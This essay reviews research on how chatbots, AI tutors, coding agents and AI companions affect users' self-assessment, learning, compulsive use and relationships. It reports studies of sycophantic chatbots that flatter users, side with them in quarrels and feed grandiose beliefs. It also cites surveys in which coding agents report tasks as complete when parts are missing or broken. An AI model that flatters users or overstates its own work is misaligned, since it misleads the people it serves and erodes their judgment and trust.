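In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. On average they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5 right. People who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. So ChatGPT's help added about 3.5 points, and people overestimated their scores by about the same amount.

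ChatGPT may not have made them overconfident. The researchers ran a second experiment with its own comparison group and offered both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| Second experiment | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people overestimated their scores by nearly four points whether or not they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so it didn't widen the gap. In the first experiment, AI users had looked about twice as biased as people without AI, but that test was less fair because the people without AI came from a different study and had no bonus to earn.

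In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people before and after the test how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer barely changed, from 11.64 to 11.61, though the researchers make little of this result. After some 40 minutes of getting answers from ChatGPT, people did not credit themselves with its ability. They probably did overrate their unaided ability, judging by the 9.5 in the earlier study, but they were already doing so before the test.

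People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In the second experiment, ChatGPT users rated their confidence at 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong, while people without AI rated theirs at 78 and 73.

The size of these overestimates depends on the model. Participants used GPT-4o, which averaged 13.65 correct answers out of 20 on its own. A leading model of late 2026 would probably get nearly all 20 right, so someone who used it and guessed 17 would be underestimating their score. A better model can therefore eliminate people's overestimates of their work with AI by raising their scores, without making them better at judging what they can do alone.

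### Praise from a chatbot

Praise from a chatbot gives people a reason to think better of themselves, while copying its answers to logic problems gives them little. Chatbots have learned to praise because users reward it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people held short conversations with chatbots, mostly about divisive political topics. Some talked to a chatbot that affirmed their views and others to one that challenged them. The first experiment also had a group who chatted about cats and dogs, and another who discussed gun control with a version of ChatGPT that had no special instructions, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

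The flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, and led them to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Discussing gun control for a few minutes doesn't make people more intelligent, so their self-regard rose without a matching rise in ability. This is a better example of a false feeling of competence than the test scores are, because the chatbot itself caused it.

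Given a choice, people also picked the flattering chatbots over the disagreeable ones, and they considered the flattering ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The third experiment separated the chatbots' one-sided facts from their validation. Opinions became more extreme mainly because of the facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the advice chatbots give about quarrels. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 online posts about disputes where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half the chatbots approved of what the person had done and half disapproved.

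People whose chatbot approved of their actions felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. They rated its replies as 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. In a separate experiment with 801 people, which used an imagined quarrel, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval swayed them just as much.

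The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A sensible friend would rarely go that far. Some of the difference may come from people feeling condemned rather than flattered, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read those as approval.

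Feeling in the right is also not quite the same as feeling competent, although both are judgments of oneself that a chatbot can raise without changing any facts. Right after a single conversation, people said they would return, but as with games, what they said may be a poor guide to whether they did.

Longer studies are rarer. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and a flattering one consistently made them feel good in the moment. But the researchers found none of the later benefits that support from other people usually brings. Participants became no more intellectually humble or connected to the people in their lives. This comes closer to the use people might regret,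 since the reward is immediate but brings no lasting benefit. It still doesn't show that anyone used the chatbot more than they wanted to.

In extreme cases, people have come to believe they have made historic discoveries. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations of this kind and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One described an idea as the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the percentage does not measure how often chatbots do this in ordinary use.

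Praise may affect people much less once they notice that everyone gets it. In comments collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users complained that ChatGPT would validate any position, so they no longer knew which of its answers to believe. Others welcomed the validation, particularly as support for people with severe depression. Someone who takes comfort in the praise isn't necessarily mistaken about her abilities.

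### What people can do once the AI is gone

Using AI can also change how much people learn. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a comparison group in exams without it. Students who judged their progress by their practice scores would have thought they were doing very well.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest in debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due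 to chance.

How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code scored poorly, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored much better. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may have been more curious or more able, and would have learned more anyway.

One explanation is that learning needs some difficulty. Trying to recall an answer before looking it up feels slow and produces more mistakes, but people remember more afterwards. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties, and *Chat GPT as cognitive crutch* suggests that instant, complete answers remove them. A fluent answer may also keep a student from getting stuck and realizing that she hasn't understood something. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*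 (2026) describes this pattern in research on AI use, especially among novices, who accept answers without checking them.

Some students may turn to chatbots mainly to stop feeling stupid when they can't do an assignment. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education*, Shao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 206 engineering students about what chatbots did for them. The students reported the most benefit in relief from feeling incapable, less in autonomy and the least in relatedness. A chatbot can provide that relief whether or not a student learns anything, and the survey measured only what students said.

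Many users suspect they are losing skills. Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 students keep diaries of their encounters with AI for ten days. Time saved was the most common gain, at 22% of gains listed. Lost skills, such as critical thinking and the willingness to make an effort, were the most common loss, at 23% of losses. The students were in a research seminar on people and computers and had been asked to look for losses, so they were probably more alert to them than most users. Still, people can feel more capable in the moment and also worry that they are becoming less so. They may keep using the tool anyway because it saves them time immediately, while the loss of skill shows up months later.

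### Three trials of AI tutors

If AI always prevented learning, AI tutors would fail everywhere. Three randomised trials from 2026 gave three different results.

Pupils in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of her original classmates. Stronger pupils gained the most.

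In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the learning site Khan Academy in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The site produced small gains, which were similar with and without an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how it would affect students who used it more.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the classes of 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

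The most obvious difference is the teacher's role. A teacher who leads the session can make pupils attempt a problem before they ask for help, and can see who is only copying. University students with access to an AI tutor can more freely go straight to the answer. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the features students rate highly, such as smooth conversation and immediate answers, may reduce learning, and that a tutor available at all hours makes it easier to put work off. If so, tuning a tutor on students' ratings would make it worse at teaching.

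The tutor may also have replaced different things. A pupil in a large class with little individual help gains a source of explanations, while a university student may stop practising alone or asking her instructor. Stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained more, which suggests that learners may also need some prior knowledge to ask useful questions and follow the replies. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since the university students had presumably studied for many more years and still did worse.

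The trials also measured different outcomes. A mathematics test measures something narrower than a final grade, which can depend on homework and the instructor's marking. With only 30 instructors, some unusual classes could affect the result. Giving the same tutor to classes with and without a teacher in charge would test more directly whether supervision matters. For now, the trials show that using an AI tutor doesn't necessarily leave people less able, and that access to one doesn't reliably help.

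### Is skill with the tool real skill?

A surveyor can measure land even though she needs instruments to do it. By the same reasoning, someone who can build a website with a coding agent can build a website. If he will always have the agent, it is odd to judge his ability by how he performs without it.

This doesn't matter much when a person will still have the tool and can check what it produces. The man with the running club can see whether his calendar shows the right dates. If it doesn't, he can tell the agent and look again. Describing clearly what he wants and testing what he gets are skills, and he'll probably improve at both with practice.

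However, most of the skill behind people's scores in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment was ChatGPT's. Someone skilled at using a tool should do better with it than the tool does alone, but participants averaged 13.0 with ChatGPT, slightly below the 13.65 it averaged alone. About 55% of them beat its average, but someone who just copied its answers would do that roughly half the time. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described trusting it heavily and pasting in the questions.

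People can also fail to check an AI's answers when they most need to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 812 people, those without AI got 28% of the questions right and declined 17%. Those who could consult the AI got 10% right and declined 1%, but their average confidence rating was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

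Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. They asked the AI less often and got 17% right, but people without it got 33% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and that was enough to make people almost stop saying "I don't know", which could have protected them from giving a wrong answer. These were trick questions, so the results don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in practice. Confidence in an answer is also different from confidence in oneself, since people can trust an encyclopedia without feeling clever.

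The argument from tools fails altogether where the user has to judge or act alone. A student sits an exam without a chatbot, and an engineer may have to explain a fault in a meeting before he can consult one. A man who has quarrelled with his sister can ask a chatbot to draft an apology, but he has to decide whether he owes her one. He may decide that he doesn't if the chatbot has told him he did nothing wrong.

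Checking the AI's work also takes skill, and people may not develop that skill if the AI does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, which they would need to catch the assistant's mistakes. The man with the running club can test his sign-up form by signing up, but he doesn't know how to check whether strangers can read the members' phone numbers. He won't learn how by spending another ten evenings accepting the agent's code unread.

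## Why do some programmers find coding agents hard to put down?

A programmer using a coding agent types little. She asks for a change, waits, inspects the result and asks again. This cycle is typical of vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and paying little attention to the code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and industry writing, found the cycle in 57% of the sources that described how people work.

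Each round with a coding agent is short. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded students working with an agent and found that they sent it a new request about every three and a half minutes.

Getting stuck used to end many programming sessions. A programmer who couldn't find a bug at eleven at night had a good reason to go to bed, because another hour would probably achieve nothing. With an agent, she can paste in the error message and ask for another attempt. Finishing a feature may not end the session either, since she can request the next one in a sentence or two.

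Waiting for an agent could give programmers a break, but they can fill the time by starting a second agent on something else. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites research by Chou and colleagues, who watched livestreams of vibe coding and found that people spent over 20% of the time waiting for the AI. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) reports that UC Berkeley researchers observed a US technology company where workers had fewer breaks in their day because they sent prompts during lunch and just before leaving their desks.

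### What programmers report

The software developer Armin Ronacher barely slept when he first got hooked on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Agent Psychosis* (Ronacher, 2026) describes two months of excessive prompting in which he built many tools and felt great about them. He later realised that he didn't use quite a few of them, or that they didn't work as he had thought. Building something had become so easy that using or polishing it seemed hard by comparison. He still calls agents "a huge productivity boost", but he thinks someone running a tenth agent in parallel at three in the morning may need a break, and he wonders how often he is that person.

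LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, interviewed others with similar stories. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising firm WPP, was working later into the day because "I can't get myself to get up from the computer." Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, said he'd had a normal social life until the previous year, but now spent his weekends on side projects. He had always stayed up late when he felt close to something new, and "now it feels like I'm onto something new every day."

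Willison (2026) quotes another engineer, Tom Dale, who said that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was having some kind of mental health crisis. Dale mentioned compulsive use of agents and near-manic episodes.

These accounts show that some experienced programmers have trouble stopping. We can't use them to estimate how many, because journalists are less likely to write about programmers who stop easily. LeadDev also found that the most excited users seemed to feel these effects most intensely, and Sims expects the effects to ease as the excitement fades. The test set out at the start was whether people use a product more than they would endorse on reflection. Ronacher's account comes closest to meeting it, because he later judged that he had overdone it.

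### Is it dark flow?

Thomas takes Ronacher's story as evidence that vibe coding can produce dark flow, the deep absorption that gamblers feel at slot machines. She argues that programmers get misleading feedback, can't tell whether the challenge matches their skill, and believe they have more control than they do. She also says that the makers of AI models, like those of slot machines, engineer their products to maximise users' psychological reactions.

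Her point about feedback has the most support. She compares Ronacher's unused tools to losses disguised as wins, and watching an agent produce hundreds of lines of code to hearing a slot machine's celebratory noises. Agents often overstate what they have done. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

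The amount of code is a poor guide to progress too. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports figures from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Customers ran the service 59% more often, but the median team ran it 7% less often on its main branch, the official version of its software. Programmers at a company that followed both trends would have seen far more activity without a matching rise in finished work.

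However, a slot machine player cannot turn a disguised loss into a real win, while a programmer can test the sign-up form and have the agent fix it. The feedback misleads her most when a fault takes months to appear or when she never checks.

The comparison with gambling is weaker when it comes to skill. Nothing a gambler knows will improve a spin, but Ronacher says that good results from an agent depend on the programmer supplying context, making trade-offs and using her own knowledge. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* reports that nine of the 13 experienced developers observed at work carefully reviewed every change. Thomas agrees that expertise helps, but thinks its effect on the results is hard to see. Her description fits the man with the running club better than it fits these developers, because he can't read the code and so can't easily tell whether a failure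 came from a vague request or from a task too hard for the agent.

Thomas points out that an agent often presents a list of ways to proceed. A programmer who picks one may feel in control while the list leads her toward an approach she wouldn't have chosen on her own. Chou and colleagues saw something more like gambling. People sent the same prompt again and again, hoping for a better result, which the researchers called "dice rolling".

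Rerunning a failed prompt can be sensible, because the same prompt can produce different code each time, but it soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose an agent can fulfil half of a programmer's requests, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and can never fulfil the other half. After one failure, the chance that a request is feasible is one in three. After four, it is one in 17, and the next attempt has about a 3% chance of working. The programmer would do better to rewrite the request or fix the problem herself, but, as with a slot machine that has stopped paying out, no single failure shows that it is time to stop.

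Thomas's claim about the makers of coding agents is the least supported. She is right that training on users' reactions encourages flattery, but she gives no evidence that any company has tuned a coding agent to make sessions longer.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Thomas also cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to show that programmers misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

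Developers in the trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. A false impression of speed could plausibly keep someone working, though the trial didn't measure whether anyone struggled to stop.

The slowdown itself was uncertain. METR's margin of error ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, and that covers only chance variation within one trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results might differ if other researchers repeated the trial. If repeats varied as much as medical and economic trials do, their results could range from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase.

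The trial is also out of date. In August 2025, METR started a larger one with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026, it reported that AI had cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). Both margins of error included zero effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, largely because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand, and wrote: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. If developers withheld the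 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated how much it helps.

This refusal may have reflected dependence in some developers. Someone who has lost the habit of working unaided, or who finds it unbearably dull, will turn down an experiment that takes the agent away, but so will someone for whom the agent saves 18 hours. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which someone could say for either reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave everyone less reason to put up with inconvenience.

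To separate the two, researchers could find tasks on which agents save no time and see whether developers still refuse to do them unaided. For now, there is only slight evidence that usefulness explains part of the refusal. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI sped up work by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI helps, though TFD didn't calculate margins of error. A rough adjustment for the missing developers and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%.

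In February, METR thought that AI probably did speed up these developers, and by more than it had a year earlier. The tools have kept improving since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, people tried to make a program run faster using one of two models. Those with the newer model got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older one did in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it didn't measure the total gain. Even so, the slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a good description of what agents do for programmers.

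People may still overrate the gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

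METR attributes the difference between speed and value to the tasks people choose. A researcher with an agent might build an interactive dashboard for her data in 20 minutes. She feels enormously productive because it would have taken her days by hand, but without the agent she would rightly not have built it. Ronacher's unused tools fit this description. A programmer can be right about how fast she built something and still overestimate the value of her evening's work, because the agent has made it so easy to build things that nobody needs.

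### Effort and interest

If agents put programmers into an absorbed, flow-like state, researchers might find signs of it in the brain. Schutz and colleagues used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, on 11 students during two 20-minute sessions each. Each student used an agent in one session and an AI assistant that mostly proposed changes for the student to apply in the other. One session was on the student's own project and the other was on unfamiliar code.

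The researchers measured interest by comparing activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain. More activity on the left suggests that someone is drawn towards what they are doing. With the agent, the students' scores stayed close to zero, which is neutral, even on their own projects. With the assistant, scores on their own projects leaned towards interest, at 0.38. Mental load was also higher with the agent. On students' own projects, the index of load was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and twice that level with the assistant.

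Schutz and colleagues suggest that the agent took over making the changes, which students found rewarding, and left them to check the results, which was tiring. The students seldom checked very deeply, reading the code in about a third of their rounds with the agent, compared with roughly two-thirds with the assistant.

This is a small study, and the comparison on students' own projects is especially weak. The headset failed in two sessions, leaving usable recordings from only three students who used the agent on their own project. They were compared with six different students who used the assistant on theirs, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. The study also had no session without AI, and 20 minutes in a laboratory may be very different from a Saturday night of coding at home.

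In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of the developers surveyed said agents made coding more enjoyable, and 72% said agents reduced mental effort. Yet half of respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five parts of supervising them were very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint was having to understand and review code they hadn't written. So an agent may reduce developers' effort overall and still leave them with hours of concentrated checking.

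People can use AI compulsively even when their interest is weak. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports on interviews with computing students, some of whom compared their use of AI to an addiction. They described a loss of control rather than enjoyment. They thought AI was harming their learning but felt powerless to stop using it. One tried to solve problems alone first and turned to AI when stuck. That sounds more like a way to escape feeling incapable than a drive for mastery.

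Another worry is that programmers who hand work to agents will stop making an effort themselves. Awan (2026) looked for this among 669 developers in 103 repositories (shared stores of code) before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Coding effort stayed stable. Testing improved a little, and developers' written descriptions of their changes grew by 77%, though an agent may have written some of that text. Reviews of other people's code became quicker and less detailed, but this also happened in the repositories without agents. So these developers hadn't become passive, but Awan's measures don't show whether they were working longer than they wanted to.

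### Nights, weekends and failed attempts to stop

Coddy Tech, a vendor, surveyed 305 developers for its "AI Coding Addiction Report", which SUN MEDIA's *八成開發者陷AI寫碼依賴困境 生產力迷思恐釀職場倦怠* (2026) summarises in Chinese. In the survey, 43% said they had kept coding after hours when they had meant to stop, and 32% said they had delayed sleep. Coddy Tech has an interest in striking numbers, and developers who feel addicted may have been more likely to respond. Compulsive use also involves repeatedly failing to stop in ways that harm the rest of a person's life, so working late once is not enough to show it.

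de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals and got two very different pictures. They asked ten questions modelled on signs of addiction, such as spending more time with AI than intended or planning to rely on it less and failing. On most of these, more than half the respondents chose "often" or "very often". But when the researchers asked people to describe a working day without AI, hardly anyone mentioned distress. Forty-five expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect.

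De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that addiction-like behaviour was marginal and that most people depended on AI because it was useful. They base this largely on written answers about losing access to AI at work, but someone who can't stop prompting at midnight might cope well with that loss. On the other hand, the researchers hadn't validated their ten questions, and "more time than intended" could describe an ordinary task that overran. Researchers would learn more by asking people about the last evening they meant to stop, what happened, and whether they minded the next day.

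Logs avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on memory. They generally show more work at odd hours, though the size of the increase varies widely. According to LeadDev, the analytics firm Multitudes tracked more than 500 developers and found that those using AI made 19.6% more commits (saved changes to code) outside their usual hours.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a much smaller difference. About 37.2% of commits containing AI-written code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits, and there was no consistent difference at weekends. However, comparing commits can miss a change in when people work, because a programmer who stays up late with an agent may also write some code by hand, which makes both kinds of commit late.

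LeadDev also reports that ActivTrak, in a study of 163,638 employees in all kinds of jobs, attributed a 46% rise in Saturday work and a 58% rise in Sunday work to AI. The study covered 2023 to 2025, and many other workplace changes in that period could also have contributed to the rises.

Timestamps may overstate how late people work, because an agent can save its changes at two in the morning while the programmer is asleep. They also don't distinguish a parent who worked at night after taking the afternoon off from an engineer who couldn't stop working. The logs make it likely that some programmers have moved work into their evenings, but they are weak evidence of compulsion.

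### Pressure, limits and pleasure

Many programmers have reasons to keep using agents besides how it feels to use them. Thomas describes managers who set quotas for AI-generated code and threaten poor performance reviews for anyone who falls short. Half of the developers in Coddy Tech's survey said their employers expected more output because of AI. Respondents who used AI for more than 20 hours a week were 74% more likely than light users to have had a raise or promotion. This may be because ambitious people both use more AI and get promoted more, but anyone who notices the pattern still has a good career reason to spend more hours using agents.

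Some employers directly reward use of the tool. The blog post *Your CEO is suffering from AI psychosis* reports that Shopify and Meta made AI use a factor in performance reviews, and that some companies keep internal leaderboards of who uses the most tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies count to measure usage. Like a daily streak in a language-learning app, such a leaderboard rewards people for using the product even if they achieve nothing with it. An engineer could climb it by leaving ten agents running on a pointless task. The blog post is weak evidence of how common leaderboards are, but Ronacher also describes groups of enthusiasts who seem to compete over how many agents they can run at once.

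Fear can keep programmers using agents even when no manager pressures them. Thomas describes developers who worry that everyone around them has become ten times as productive. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, quotes a junior engineer who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" and worried that the next model might make his job unnecessary. Someone in his position might spend his weekends with an agent out of fear and get little sense of mastery from it.

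Pressure from employers can't be the only cause, because some of the people most affected have no employer pushing them. Celebi said that nobody had told him to work late. Srinivasa Desikan also describes Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience who chooses his own hours and projects. Willison can run four agents on four problems at once, and is worn out by about eleven in the morning. The work itself exhausts him, but the exhaustion also limits his day, and Ronacher seems not to have felt such a limit during his two sleepless months.

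Usage limits could shorten sessions or prolong them. Ronacher notes that people who had never programmed before lose their new powers as soon as they reach their subscription's limit. The limit can give a session a natural end, as getting stuck once did. But if the allowance resets at one in the morning, someone cut off at eleven may wait up for it, and someone with allowance left may hurry to use it before it lapses. A company could test the effect by moving the reset time for a random half of its users and comparing when the two groups go offline.

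Building things is also fun. Alon Sabi, a backend developer, told LeadDev that he goes to bed later because he is excited about his projects, one of which was a game for his family to play together. He also spends time away from his desk now that he doesn't have to type out every function, and goes for walks while he works out what to ask the agent for next. If he is glad of the late nights, then this is a hobby rather than exploitation.

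Sabi's pleasure and Ronacher's two months may have looked much the same to an observer at the time. If novelty keeps programmers up, their late nights should become rarer as the months pass. If compulsion does, the late nights should continue even after they have decided to cut down. Researchers could tell novelty from compulsion by following the same programmers for a year and asking them each week which late sessions they were glad of.

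## What control do AI companions give their users, and what do they take away?

People use AI companions mainly to feel connected to others. A woman who gets home from a late shift to an empty flat can tell a companion about her day and get an interested reply. A friend who was still awake could do the same, but no friend would let her choose his personality, rewrite what he has just said or erase the evening from his memory. The companion gives her this control as well as company, and the control may make her feel freer and more capable.

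Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talked to an AI for social purposes. They sorted respondents into five groups, from those who treated the AI as an object to those who felt closely bonded to it. The most bonded group, about 6% of the sample, rated how well the AI met their need for relatedness at 6.0 out of 7, and the most distant group rated it at 2.7. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in these ratings but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The 34% is partly due to how the researchers formed the groups, because they used questions about closeness, among other things.

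The bonded group also cared most about the AI's practical usefulness, with a score of 6.95 out of 7 compared with 4.56 in the most distant group. People who want a friend from an AI therefore seem to want a capable helper too, so competence may matter. But the survey didn't measure competence or autonomy, and three-quarters of participants named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion.

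### Choosing, rewriting and rewinding

Users have some control over a companion before the first conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Nomi users describe the character they want in their own words. A Paradot character has an age, a job, a home city and a voice. People also choose their human friends, but only from people who already exist and who may not want the friendship.

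Character.AI users can also choose facts for a character to always remember, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families. People don't have this control over a human partner's memory.

A Character.AI user who dislikes a reply can "swipe" to replace it with another. Users can also rewind a chat to an earlier message, as some did to get around a fault that PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Caveduck, another character chat service, lets users edit or delete the character's messages as well as their own, according to its documentation. SillyTavern's *Chatting*, a manual page for a chat program, advises anyone who regrets a message to edit it and then swipe for a new response.

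Suppose a man tells his AI companion that he forgot his sister's birthday, and it replies that he always puts himself first. He can swipe for new replies until it tells him that anyone could forget. He can also write that reply for the character himself, or go back and leave the birthday out of his message. If a human friend had made the remark, he could not erase it and might wonder whether it was true.

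Leaving a companion is just as easy. Users can permanently delete a Character.AI chat, and Digital Trends explains how. They don't have to give a reason or worry about how mutual friends will react.

The controls in AI companions work, unlike the stopper button on a slot machine, but they can still give users a false idea of their own abilities. A user who swipes away every cold or puzzled reply is left with a conversation in which everything he said was well received, and he may conclude that he is good company.

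The company can also take the controls away, and users have no say in it. Later in October 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that users of Character.AI's new interface complained that they could no longer edit replies. Paying subscribers could switch back to the old interface. In March 2026, according to the blog RoboRhythms, Character.AI began limiting how many times a day free users could swipe, to reduce running costs.

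### What users say about it

Users often say they value a companion because it won't judge them. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people in at least eight countries who had used companions for between four months and five years. One described it as socialising "on a deeper level without all the baggage". Another had been hurt while dating and felt safe with a companion that couldn't hurt her. These users have autonomy in the psychologists' sense, because they can say what they want without pressure. They have it mostly because the companion doesn't object, whether or not they ever use the edit button.

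Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, looked for all three needs in about 5,370 posts from 11 Reddit forums on companions, mental health, religion and technology. They linked competence to getting help with coping. One user, so absorbed in chatting that it affected his work, told his favourite character to hold him to his goals and send him back to his job. He said this worked only because he had set the limits himself. The researchers linked autonomy to thinking through questions of faith and meaning. For example, a Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby asked a chatbot to translate a scripture.

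Huang and colleagues suspect that the sense of competence people gain this way is often misleading, because they may be leaning on the chatbot instead of learning to cope. The users' posts can't show whether this is right, because people who post about their companions may be unusually attached or worried, and nobody measured how well they were coping.

Some of the people Eom and Renner interviewed stopped, or expected to stop, once they got what they wanted. One had used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse her dealings with other people, then deleted it because "I realized I can do it on my own." Another was using Claude to get through a stressful period and expected to stop afterwards. Others became more involved. One man created a character to help him learn a new job in healthcare, started chatting to it about other things, and eventually called it a friend. Eom and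 Renner recruited through forums for companion users, where people who have stopped for good are less likely to see an invitation, so their interviews show that both outcomes happen but not which is more common.

People may not need much control over a character to become attached to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI, then had some of them chat once a week with a plain chatbot with no personality to choose. Of the 110 who started, 84 took part in the fourth week. Participants rated the plain chatbot below their own companions in the second week, but the gap began to close in the third. By the fourth, they reported similar attachment to both, though their bond with the plain one was still less intense. All of them already had a companion, so they may have carried over habits from using it, and those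 who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out.

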